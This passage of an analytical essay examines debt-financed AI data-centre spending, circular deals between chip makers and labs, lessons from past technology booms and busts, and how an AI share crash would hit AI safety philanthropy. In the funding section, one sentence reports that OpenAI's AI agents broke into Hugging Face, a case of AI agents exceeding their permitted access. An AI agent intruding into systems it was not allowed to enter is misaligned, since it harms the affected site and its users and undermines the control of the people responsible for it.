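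This can be an excellent investment if the lab succeeds, but if it fails, the shares become worthless and the $7 billion of profit turns out not to have been real. Anyone who values the chip maker based on its profits, or lends to a data centre because of the lab's orders, is relying on demand that the chip maker funded. Puga and her co-authors warn that such deals inflate the expected revenues of both companies.

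Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. When Anthropic's value rises, they report the gain as "other income", so their profits can rise because investors have become more optimistic about one of their customers.

Suppliers in many industries lend to their buyers, and this isn't a sign of fraud. The amount of final demand is what matters. A lab that earns enough from its own users to pay for its chips would have bought them without the supplier's help. Circular deals make final demand hard to judge from outside, because the accounts show the same spending on chips whether the money came from users or suppliers.

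### The case that the debt is safe

Many borrowers are among the most profitable companies in history. If the seven companies in the Fed's sample paid 5% interest on their $800 billion of recorded debt, they would pay $40 billion a year. Nvidia alone made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, and its revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua (2026).

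The unrecorded commitments are also manageable at this level of income. If the $3 trillion the Fed counts came due evenly over 15 years, the seven companies would owe $200 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone generated $420 billion in cash from operations in 2025. All seven could probably meet their commitments even in a bad year, but only by spending much less on new construction, which would hurt chip makers and developers.

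Slok argues that the lenders can wait out a downturn because pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds often don't need their money back for decades, while bank depositors can withdraw theirs overnight. He cites research finding that insurers steadied asset prices during downturns by acting as "safe hands". He also expects many private data-centre loans to lose less in a slump than unsecured bonds, because they are backed by both a large company's guarantee and physical assets.

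This is a good reason to doubt that AI debt could cause a sudden panic like the one in 2008. But Slok's main example is a data centre with a useful life of 20 years, which fits the building and its power supply much better than the chips, and the chips make up a large part of the cost. His firm also earns money from this kind of lending. The Fed considers leverage at life insurers high by past standards, which leaves them less room to absorb losses.

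Some supposedly patient investors have also tried to withdraw their money. Shares in business development companies have recently fallen, and private credit funds are still limiting withdrawals while more money leaves than arrives. The limits keep the funds from having to sell loans in a hurry, but also leave them with little to lend, so a borrower that needs to refinance may have to look elsewhere.

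The demand for computing power is harder to assess. Slok expects it to outgrow supply, as he says has tended to happen with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. Microsoft's backlog and Nvidia's sales both fit his view. But AI companies pay for some of these orders with venture capital, of which they raised $220 billion in the first part of 2026. If investors stopped providing it, part of the demand would disappear at once.

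Revenue from AI's final users may not grow fast enough to repay the debts on time. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that studies of single tasks often find AI saves workers 20% to 50% of their time, but estimates of the gain in productivity growth across the whole economy are mostly below 1%, because companies find it hard to adopt the technology on a large scale. The research firm Gartner projects that through 2030, AI revenue will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Forecasts of AI revenue have often been too low, so the gap may well turn out smaller. But strong demand in 2035 would come too late to repay a loan due in 2030.

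### What central banks expect

Officials have become more worried as borrowing has grown. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought a crash in AI shares was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, largely because companies were not financing the boom with debt. That December, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors providing about half of the money, mostly as debt. It warned that closer links between AI companies and credit markets would make a fall in asset prices more dangerous.

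In January, BIS researchers (2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices were far higher than debt markets implied for the same companies. By the autumn, 87% of the 23 market contacts surveyed for the Fed named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 in the spring. The survey is so small that it is better evidence of a change in mood than of the chance of a crash.

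The central banks still don't expect AI debt to bring down the banking system. The Fed describes American banks as sound, and it tests every year whether the largest could survive a severe recession. The ECB thinks European banks could suffer through their links to other lenders, even if they own few AI assets. It simulated a severe shock to private credit markets and found that the direct losses to financial institutions in the euro area were limited, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Losses were larger once falling prices spread to shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies. Insurers and pension funds were the most exposed.

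The ECB also compares private credit with the subprime mortgages at the centre of the 2008 crisis. American private credit was 4.7% of GDP at the end of 2024, less than half the 10.9% that subprime mortgages had reached. The comparison is reassuring about private credit, but the 4.7% excludes ordinary corporate bonds and other commitments, which make up much of the debt behind AI.

Barr mainly worries that nobody can easily see who would bear the losses. In the Hyperion deal, one campus involves a tenant, a joint venture, a separate borrower and the funds that bought its bonds, and each of those funds may have borrowed from a bank. If AI prices fell sharply, investors who couldn't tell which funds held the bad loans might withdraw from all of them, including those with no AI debt.

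## What past technology booms and busts show

Investors have funded new networks several times before and often lost money. Four of these booms resemble the AI boom because they combined a new technology, high share prices and heavy construction. Britain built railways in the 1840s, and the United States doubled its railroad network between 1865 and 1873. In the 1920s American companies brought electricity and radio to most cities, and in the late 1990s they laid fibre-optic cable for the internet. Share prices fell steeply after all four booms. The networks stayed in use, but the economic damage ranged from a mild recession to the Great Depression.

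The American investment figures in the table are averages that Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, compares with spending on AI.

| | British railways, 1840s | US railroads, to 1873 | Electricity and radio, 1920s | Internet and telecoms, 1996–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, share of GDP | About 7% in 1847, the peak year | 2.4% a year, 1865–1890 | 1.1% a year, 1905–1925 (electricity only) | 0.8% a year, 1996–2003 (telecoms and fibre) |
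| Who paid | Shareholders, in instalments | Mostly bondholders, many of them European | Shareholders, often with borrowed money, and bondholders | Shareholders for internet firms, bondholders and banks for telecoms |
| Interest rates | Bank of England rate of 2.5% in 1845, 8% in late 1847 | 7.3% on Northern Pacific's bonds | Fed lending rate of 3.5% in early 1928, 6% by August 1929 | Real ten-year rate of about 4% in early 2000 |
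| Fall in prices | Railway shares, about two-thirds by 1850 | American shares, almost half by 1877 | Dow Jones industrial shares, 89% by 1932 | Nasdaq, 78% by 2002 |
| Damage elsewhere | Banking and trade crisis of 1847 | Banking panic and a long slump | Great Depression | Eight-month recession |
| What stayed useful | About 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, up from 2,000 in 1843 | About 70,000 miles of railroad | Power in about two-thirds of homes by 1930 | Cable that later carried internet traffic |

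### Who took the risk in each boom

In 1845, British investors usually paid about a tenth of a railway share's price at first and promised the rest in instalments, which the company called in as it built the line. An investor who put down £2 on a £20 share doubled her money if the price rose to £22. Calls for the other £18 came mostly after share prices had started to fall, and many investors had to sell other assets to pay them. The railways contributed to the crisis of 1847, along with bad harvests and failed speculation in grain. Leases and take-or-pay contracts for data centres create similar obligations to pay later.

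American railroads relied much more on bonds. The bank Jay Cooke & Company had advanced money to the Northern Pacific railroad and expected to recover it by selling the railroad's bonds to the public. A stock-market crash in Vienna in May 1873 made European investors more cautious, and the bank could not sell enough bonds. It closed on 18 September, and the New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days. The standard chronology of American recessions dates the slump that followed from 1873 to 1879, although later estimates of industrial output suggest a shorter decline. Builders of data centres face a similar danger if they rely on short-term loans that they expect to refinance.

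Electricity companies in the 1920s borrowed through layers of holding companies. Suppose a power company has $100 million of plants and lines, and owes $70 million on them. A holding company buys all its shares for $30 million, borrowing $20 million of it. A second holding company then buys all the first one's shares for $10 million, borrowing $6 million of it. The second company's shareholders control $100 million of equipment with $4 million of their own money, and a 4% fall in the equipment's value leaves them with nothing. Samuel Insull's utility group, which had sold shares and bonds to hundreds of thousands of small investors, collapsed in 1932. Stock-market speculators were also borrowing, and by October 1929 loans to brokers had reached about $8.5 billion, or 8% of GDP.

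The 1929 stock market crash was only part of the reason the 1930s were so bad. Thousands of banks failed over the next few years, and the money supply shrank by about a third. Most economists blame these events for the depth of the Depression.

Shareholders took most of the losses on the internet companies of the late 1990s. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, and lenders lost tens of billions of dollars when firms such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. But American banks as a whole stayed sound, and GDP fell by less than 1%.

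Only the British boom clearly began with low interest rates. Northern Pacific had to offer 7.3% on its bonds, and real interest rates in early 2000 were higher than they are in 2026. A technology boom can therefore be unsound even when rates are high, and it doesn't require a saving glut. Savings still played a part. Europeans bought American railroad bonds, and Bernanke found that foreign savings flowed into American shares before 2000.

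The amount of construction doesn't explain the damage after a crash either. Britain spent a far larger share of its income on railways than the United States spent on electricity, yet the slump that followed the 1929 crash was much worse than the one that followed Britain's railway boom.

Some other trait could seem to separate the harmful booms from the mild ones, but four cases are too few to trust such a pattern. Suppose we class two of the four as harmful and compare them all on six unrelated traits, each present in two cases. Any one trait has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the harmful pair by luck, and the chance that at least one of the six does is about two in three. We need larger samples to find out what makes a crash harmful.

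### AI spending compared with earlier build-outs

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on AI data centres will equal 2.8% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is more than the average for railroads, electricity or telecoms, and more than the 1.6% that the United States spent on interstate highways from 1956 to 1973. He starts with a campus that costs $8.2 billion and uses 200 megawatts of power, about as much as 150,000 to 200,000 homes. Developers have announced or planned up to 200 gigawatts of new capacity, equal to a thousand of these campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion. He spreads that cost over eight years and assumes that GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

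The comparison sets planned AI spending against what earlier builders actually spent. In 1846 the British Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new railway, but companies never built about a third of it. If AI developers also dropped a third of their plans, spending would average about 1.9% of GDP, less than was spent on the railroads.

The periods also differ, since the railroad average covers 25 years, including the slump after 1873, while the AI figure covers only the years of expected rapid building. A Columbia Business School article about the paper describes AI spending as larger than the railroad boom at its peak, but the paper compares only averages, and railroad spending must have been above its 2.4% of GDP average in its peak years. Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't give sources for the historical percentages.

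The difference in what the money buys matters more. Of the campus's $8.2 billion cost, $5.6 billion is for computing equipment and $2.6 billion is for buildings and power supplies. If only the buildings and power supplies last for decades, the United States is planning to spend about 0.9% of GDP a year on durable AI infrastructure, close to the 0.8% it spent on telecoms. Railroads' iron rails also wore out quickly, but their routes, bridges and embankments lasted. After a crash, the owners of unused fibre could wait for demand to catch up, whereas a company with unused chips has only a few years to find customers for them.

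### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested Eugene Fama's view that nobody can predict when a boom will end. The study covered 40 American industries and found that a crash followed about half of all steep price rises. The table shows how often shares fell by at least 40% within two years of price rises of different sizes.

| Rise over two years | Crashes in US industries | Crashes in foreign sectors |
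|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

In an ordinary two-year period, an American industry had a 14% chance of crashing and a foreign sector a 24% chance. The foreign data cover 107 doublings in 31 countries, mostly since the mid-1990s, and the results are similar to the American ones.

Fama was still right that a doubling in price alone is a poor predictor of average returns. In the two years after doubling, the 40 industries performed about as well as the market on average. Even the 21 that later crashed rose by another 30% on average before peaking about six months after the doubling. American health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three more years.

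Other information helped to identify the industries that would crash. Their prices had become more volatile and had risen faster towards the end, companies had issued more new shares, and young firms had outperformed old ones. Heavy trading was common both in industries that crashed and in those that didn't, so it did not help to tell them apart. Neither did sales growth among American industries. By this evidence, Nvidia's doubling of revenue is little protection against a crash in its shares, and a wave of new share sales by AI companies would be a warning sign.

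The 40 industries amount to fewer than 40 separate tests, because four of them belonged to the dot-com boom and several others, including utilities and electrical equipment, belonged to the boom of the 1920s. Greenwood and his co-authors allow for this overlap in their statistics, but the 80% figure rests on only 15 industries and probably on fewer separate booms.

It is also unclear how the results apply to AI. The S&P 500's 80% rise in almost four years is too small and too slow to qualify, and the study covers single industries, not the whole market. A narrower group, such as chip makers, may have qualified at some point since 2022. In the 21 crashes, the wider market lost an average of 13% over two years, so the losses usually spread beyond the industry.

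### Borrowing and the cost of a crash

An investor who buys $100 of shares with her own money loses $30 if they fall by 30%, and can wait for them to recover. If she borrowed $80 of the $100, the same fall means she loses her own $20 and owes $10 more than the shares are worth. Her lender may make her sell, which pushes the price down further and can put other borrowers in the same position. The lender may also cut credit to others, as in the crises Kindleberger studied.

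Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, looked for this effect in 17 rich countries since 1870. They use "bubble" for a price that climbs well above its trend and later drops by more than 15% within three years, whether or not it exceeded fundamental value. They compared recessions according to what happened in the preceding expansion. The table shows average GDP per person five years after each recession began, relative to its level at the start.

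| What came before the recession | GDP per person after five years |
|---|---|
| No bubble | +6.1% |
| Share bubble, slow growth in bank lending | +4.8% |
| Share bubble, fast growth in bank lending | +2.5% |
| Housing bubble, slow growth in bank lending | +4.2% |
| Housing bubble, fast growth in bank lending | −1.9% |

Housing bubbles with fast lending growth were clearly the worst. The evidence about shares is weaker, because the gap between share bubbles with slow and fast lending growth is 2.3 points and the margins of error are nearly as large. Once Jordà and his co-authors allow for pre-recession economic conditions and look only at the years since 1948, the extra loss from a share bubble after five years is 0.8 points with slow lending growth and 1.5 points with fast lending growth, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

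The same economists later summarised the work in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016). With the years from 2007 onwards left out, recoveries from share bubbles were about the same whether lending had grown quickly or slowly. Credit made a clear difference only after housing bubbles.

Share crashes have also become less likely to come with a banking crisis. Before the Second World War, 6 of the 10 recessions that followed a share bubble alone were financial crises. Since the war, 7 of 37 have been. Over the same postwar period, financial crises made up 14 of the 25 recessions that followed a housing bubble, with or without a share bubble, and 2 of the 26 that followed an expansion with neither. Deposit insurance and quicker action by central banks may explain part of the drop since the war.

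The United States also had a housing boom in the 1920s, driven by easy credit. House prices fell in the middle of the decade, and the resulting foreclosures weakened lenders before the 1929 share crash. This makes 1929 a poor example of what a fall in technology shares does on its own.

For AI, the main weakness of this research is that it measures only total bank lending to all borrowers. Much of the debt behind data centres consists of bonds and private credit, so an AI boom could fall into the table's "slow lending" row even if the builders had borrowed recklessly. The results suggest that a crash in AI shares would probably do moderate damage, but they can't show whether AI's particular kind of debt would make the damage worse.

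### Did concentrated wealth come before the busts?

The best-known argument for a link between inequality and crises uses the 1920s and the 2000s. Kumhof and Rancière (2010) point out in *Leveraging Inequality* that the income share of the richest 5% of Americans rose from 24% in 1920 to 34% in 1928, and from 22% in 1983 to 34% in 2007. Household debt almost doubled relative to income between 1920 and 1932, and again between 1983 and 2007. But the first of these debt periods ends three years after the crash, when collapsing incomes would have raised the ratio even if nobody had borrowed more.

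*Inequality, Leverage, and Crises* (Kumhof, Rancière and Winant, 2015) models how rising inequality can lead to a financial crisis. The rich lend part of their growing income to everyone else, who borrow to keep up their spending. The borrowers' debts grow faster than their incomes, and eventually enough households default to cause a crisis. In a 2015 summary for LSE, the researchers estimate that this process explains about three-quarters of the rise in American household debt relative to income between 1983 and 2008.

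Bordo and Meissner (2012), in *Does Inequality Lead to a Financial Crisis?*, tested whether inequality leads to financial crises using data from 14 countries from 1920 to 2000. They found that credit booms make banking crises more likely, but found no evidence that rising top incomes lead to credit booms, whereas low interest rates and economic expansions did. The inequality explanation may fit two American episodes, but on this evidence it does not hold across countries.

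Later studies mostly favour some link. *Inequality, credit and financial crises* (Perugini, Hölscher and Collie, 2015) studied 18 countries from 1970 to 2007 and found that private debt was higher where income was more concentrated. The different period may explain part of the disagreement, since it leaves out the postwar decades when inequality was low and crises were rare.

In *Historical Patterns of Inequality and Productivity around Financial Crises*, Paul (2022) set credit aside and asked whether inequality predicts crises. He first removed capital gains from the income data, because rich people sell some of their shares during a stock boom and their recorded income jumps. Inequality could then seem to predict a crash that the boom actually predicts. Between 2002 and 2007, the top 1%'s share of American income rose about twice as much with capital gains included as without them.

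Even without the gains, the top 1% share rose before crises. An unusually large four-year rise (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a crisis in the following year by about 2 percentage points, against an average of about 4%. The result held when Paul allowed for lending, share prices and house prices, and a smaller link remained when he left out the Great Depression and the Great Recession. It did not hold before the Second World War, where he has few observations. Rising inequality did not predict ordinary recessions, so it seems to matter specifically for banking trouble.

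Wealth inequality is more relevant to the AI argument than income inequality, but there is less evidence on it. Paul could find wealth data for only about ten countries, where wealth inequality did not predict crises. Jakurti (2025), in *Wealth Inequality, Asset Price Bubbles and Financial Crises*, used newer data and found that it did predict them. When the top 1%'s share of wealth grew unusually fast, the chance of a crisis rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, usually after about two years.

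That result is less solid than it looks. Jakurti's final model covers 17 crises in 12 countries, and 12 of the 17 are the 2008 crisis. To explain them, the model estimates 36 numbers: 15 for measures of past lending and wealth, nine for other economic measures and a constant for each country. A model this flexible can fit the past very well without being able to predict the next crisis.

Jakurti also reports that bubbles in shares and houses are more common after the top 1%'s wealth share has grown, but the result depends on how he defines a bubble. Cause and effect are hard to separate because rising share prices make the richest households richer. He cites research finding that in Norway the top 1% own about 80% of the shares that households hold and account for about 70% of the price swings caused by households. Rich investors can move share prices, but this does not show that more wealth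 at the top makes a crash more likely.

Inequality was rising in the United States before the crashes of 1929, 2000 and 2008, but only those of 1929 and 2008 led to banking crises. Records from the 1840s and early 1870s are too sparse to show whether it was rising then. Politics could also contribute to both inequality and financial crises. The economist Daron Acemoglu has suggested that financial deregulation both raised top incomes and made the 2008 crisis more likely.

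In the model by Kumhof and colleagues, crises come from loans to households. Paul and Jakurti use total lending, which includes loans to companies, but their results don't show which kind of loan links inequality to crises. In the AI boom, the rich own and lend to companies. A data-centre developer that defaults doesn't cut consumer spending the way an overindebted family does, so the evidence on inequality supports the AI version of the argument only indirectly.

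Paul's other main finding is that crises tended to follow several years of slow productivity growth. This is mildly reassuring, since a successful AI boom would bring fast growth. But he also cites research showing that the Great Depression, Japan's slump in the 1990s and the Great Recession each followed a technological revolution. Productivity can grow quickly while investors are building a new technology, then slow down before the debts fall due.

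### What AI has in common with these booms

The AI boom resembles harmful past booms mainly in how companies pay for it. Borrowing has grown quickly, as it did for American railroads, and separate financing vehicles rely on the same few customers to repay their debts. Some structures also leave very little room for losses. The debt on Meta's Hyperion campus is worth about 90% of the project, compared with 96% in the 1920s power company example.

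In other ways AI is closer to the internet boom. Investors have bid up shares, not houses, and most families have not borrowed to take part. The largest builders are very profitable, unlike Northern Pacific and most internet start-ups. Many of the lenders are insurers and pension funds, which can usually wait longer for their money than the banks of 1873 could. Judging by past crashes, these differences make a banking crisis less likely after an AI crash than after a housing crash.

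Even if banks suffered little damage, a crash would cause other losses. American shares lost roughly $7 trillion between 2000 and 2002, about 70% of a year's GDP. The same percentage of GDP today would be about $22 trillion. McKay estimates that households spend 3 cents a year out of each dollar of share wealth, so a loss that large would cut their spending by about $670 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. In the early 2000s, rising house prices made up for much of the lost wealth, and the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. High inflation would make cuts of that size harder now.

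The end of the construction boom would also reduce spending more this time. Halving telecoms investment from its average of 0.8% of GDP would have directly cut spending by 0.4% of GDP. Halving the 2.8% that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for AI would cut it by 1.4% of GDP, before counting any effect on share prices or lenders. Part of that loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips.

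## What a crash would do to the funding of AI safety work

AI safety work includes research on keeping advanced systems under human control, outside testing of new models, and advice to governments. Many of the groups that do this work depend on donations from technology fortunes, and AI companies are becoming a large source of those fortunes. A fall in AI shares could therefore cut the budgets of people who check what AI companies do. Frontier labs pay for their own safety teams, so a crash would affect those teams' budgets differently.

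### Who pays

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, is the best public source on AI safety funding. Many of its figures are guesses from public information, and it counts some grants twice because funders give to each other. The table adds up the bulletin's smaller entries.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
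| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Rich donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Shares in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic |
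| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $60 million | Various donors, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and former Google chief Eric Schmidt |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion | |

The 2026 column is the less reliable one. Longview's figure, for example, is double the amount by which a total on its website grew in the first half of the year. But funding has clearly grown since 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the organization was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals.

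Governments also fund some of this work. Britain started its AI institute in 2023 with £100 million, and the United States and several other countries have institutes too. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

### Which money depends on AI shares

Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, now Meta, one of the hyperscalers. If much of it is still in Meta shares, Coefficient's main source of money would shrink in an AI crash. He and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved that stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so they would not profit from it personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold any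 of the shares.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). In February, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, the same pledge was worth about $38 billion, based on an estimate cited in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company. A 70% fall from the listing price would cut the pledge to $34 billion, slightly less than in February. Such a crash would mostly hurt groups that had made plans based on the listing price.

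About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they donate, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic estimates that these shares, the founders' pledges and the new fund together set aside roughly 20% of the company for the public good.

Independent safety researchers may receive little of that money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and it gives help for workers affected by AI as an example of what the fund might do. The fund starts with 5% of the shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the listing price were the baseline, a 50% rise would take the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion.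 Because the fund can grow much faster than the company's value, the amount charities expect to receive may swing more than the share price.

The OpenAI Foundation's assets are even more concentrated. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

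Spending this slowly protects the foundation's grants. If its holdings fell by 70%, to about $50 billion, $1 billion a year would still be only 2% of them. A crash would be a bigger threat to the $25 billion that OpenAI says the foundation has committed to curing diseases and to AI resilience, meaning preparation for harms from AI. That commitment is 15% of the foundation's holdings now and would be half after the crash. The foundation would also have to find buyers for its shares in a weak market.

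Insiders have sold some shares. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth in February 2026, a few months after a similar sale at OpenAI. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash this winter would reduce the value of nearly all of that wealth.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The example fits the argument badly, because Redwood's $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025 probably came more from Facebook wealth than from Anthropic wealth. The argument is stronger for future funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments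 company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI and Anthropic listings would create $370 billion of charitable assets. Spending 10% of that a year would mean about $40 billion in grants, though the share going to safety is unknown. After a 70% fall, annual grants would be $11 billion, still more than five times what Coefficient will give to all causes in 2026.

### What a fall does to a fund

Suppose a fund has $10 billion, holds 60% of it in AI shares and pays out 5% a year, or $500 million. If AI shares fall by 70%, its AI holdings drop from $6 billion to $1.8 billion. The fund is then worth $5.8 billion and, at the same 5% rate, pays out $290 million a year, a cut of 42%.

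New groups could lose more than that. If the fund had already promised $200 million of next year's money to existing grantees, the crash would reduce its money for new grants from $300 million to $90 million, a cut of 70%.

The fund can cut grants more gradually by basing its payout on the average of its last three year-end values. If prices stayed down, the payout would be $430 million in the first year, $360 million in the second and $290 million in the third. Grantees would get $210 million more over the three years than without averaging, and the fund would end up about 4% smaller. American foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets, as Devex's *Foundations own huge amounts of stocks. Are they using them for good?* mentions, but they can pay out more.

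A fund could also choose not to cut its grants. With a 3% return after inflation, $5.8 billion would support $500 million a year for about 14 years. That may be the sensible choice for a donor who thinks the next decade will decide how AI turns out. Moskovitz and Tuna could do this, and Coefficient describes their foundation as eager to give faster, but it works only if enough of the fund is in assets it can sell.

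Selling AI shares early protects the payout if there is a crash but gives up some of the gain if there isn't. The table ignores taxes, which are small for American foundations.

| | AI shares fall by 70% | AI shares double |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the AI shares | $290 million | $800 million |
| Sell half of them first | $395 million | $650 million |
| Sell all of them first | $500 million | $500 million |

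### FTX in 2022

AI safety groups have suddenly lost a big donor before. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange once valued at $32 billion, went bankrupt in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic. The FTX Future Fund, the group's main vehicle for such grants, had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

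Money stopped partway through many projects. ProPublica, a news organisation, had won $5 million from another Bankman-Fried charity for reporting on pandemics. It received the first instalment in February 2022, but after the collapse the charity suspended the payments due in 2023 and 2024 (Fortune, 2022). A doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out when a grant never came, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. People who had already been paid worried they would have to give the money back, because American bankruptcy law can require the return of payments made in the 90 days before a company files.

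Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited the stranded grantees to apply for help. It records $753,162 for individuals who needed to change careers, and it supported organisations separately. The recovery is hard to date, but Coefficient's technical safety grants were still only $46 million in 2024 and rose sharply in 2025. By that measure, the field took about three years to have clearly more money than before, even during an AI boom.

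Falling share prices don't involve fraud, so an AI crash, unlike FTX's collapse, would not leave grantees fearing a bankruptcy court or bring the same disgrace on the field. Berger says that effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much safety funding and a cause Bankman-Fried had championed, "has a lot of baggage at this point". But in 2022 grantees still had a second large funder, Open Philanthropy, though it was under strain. Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds that year, and Open Philanthropy cut its planned 2022 giving to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. An AI crash would hit Coefficient's donors, the Anthropic donors and the OpenAI Foundation together, making it much harder for grantees to find replacement funding.

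The FTX case also shows how much selling at the wrong time can cost. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. At the listing price, those shares would be worth tens of billions, even after dilution from the shares Anthropic has issued since.

### The argument for keeping the shares

If AI is dangerous because it advances quickly, safety donors might want to own shares in the companies that profit from fast advances. Roth Tran (2019) calls this "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. Foundations often sell shares in companies whose activities they oppose. In Roth Tran's model, a foundation may do better by buying more of them, because it then has the most money when the harm it fights is greatest. The standard example is a climate charity that owns oil shares. A mission hedger deliberately takes on more of the single-company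 risk that ordinary investors try to spread out.

Take the $10 billion fund again, and suppose AI shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 70%. The fund's average payout is $500 million whether or not it owns them. But suppose also that a dollar of safety grants does three times as much good when AI advances quickly.

| | AI advances quickly, shares rise | AI advances slowly, shares fall | AI advances quickly, shares fall |
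|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in AI shares | $710 million | $290 million | $290 million |
| No AI shares | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

If only the first two columns are possible, the fund with AI shares does 21% more good on average. The third column describes a credit crash, in which lenders stop funding data centres and share prices collapse, but researchers keep improving the models on existing computers. If half of all falls in share prices are of this kind, the fund's advantage shrinks to about 8%.

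Even that assumes the last dollar does as much good as the first. Safety groups may not be able to use a sudden large increase in funding well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that the new wealth will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Losing 42% of its budget, however, would force a fund to drop good projects. If a 10% rise in grants does the same amount of good whatever the size of the budget, the advantage disappears once just under half of the falls happen while AI is still advancing quickly.

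It seems quite possible that AI adoption would continue while AI asset prices stayed low for years. People kept adopting the internet throughout the dot-com crash, but the Nasdaq did not regain its peak until 2015, so a donor who expected the decisive years to come soon could not simply have waited for prices to recover.

Owning a single company makes the hedge worse. If a rival overtook OpenAI, AI might be as dangerous as ever and the OpenAI Foundation much poorer. Roth Tran recommends the idea only for foundations with a narrow cause, and told the American Economic Association (2019) that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations." Safety funders fit that description, but it's hard to see why they should hold the great majority of their wealth this way. Keeping several years of grants in safe assets would cover the third column and still leave room for a hedge.

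A crash would also make safety work cheaper, which would partly offset the loss. Coefficient says it competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. Much of that pay is in shares. If share prices collapsed and data centres had idle computers, $290 million would buy more research than it does today.

### Whether governments would fill the gap

Governments could afford to replace safety funding lost in a crash. The $1.8 billion that safety funders expect to give in 2026 is less than 0.03% of what the US federal government spends in a year. Public research funding doesn't have to fall when the stock market does. In February 2009, during a financial crisis, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health about $10 billion extra to spend over two years.

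But the money came as part of a general stimulus and went to a decades-old agency with many good applications it could not fund. AI institutes are new and small, and a crash would reduce tax receipts and raise unemployment costs. The American government's recent sharp cuts to foreign aid are also discouraging. Private donors were left trying to replace the lost government funding, and Coefficient lists the cuts among the reasons it now sees more good uses for its own money.

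Berger thinks philanthropy's role is to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it trained. If he's right, public and private money complement each other more than they compete, and a long shortage of grants would leave the institutes with fewer people to recruit. Some laid-off lab researchers might take government jobs, though, at least for a while.

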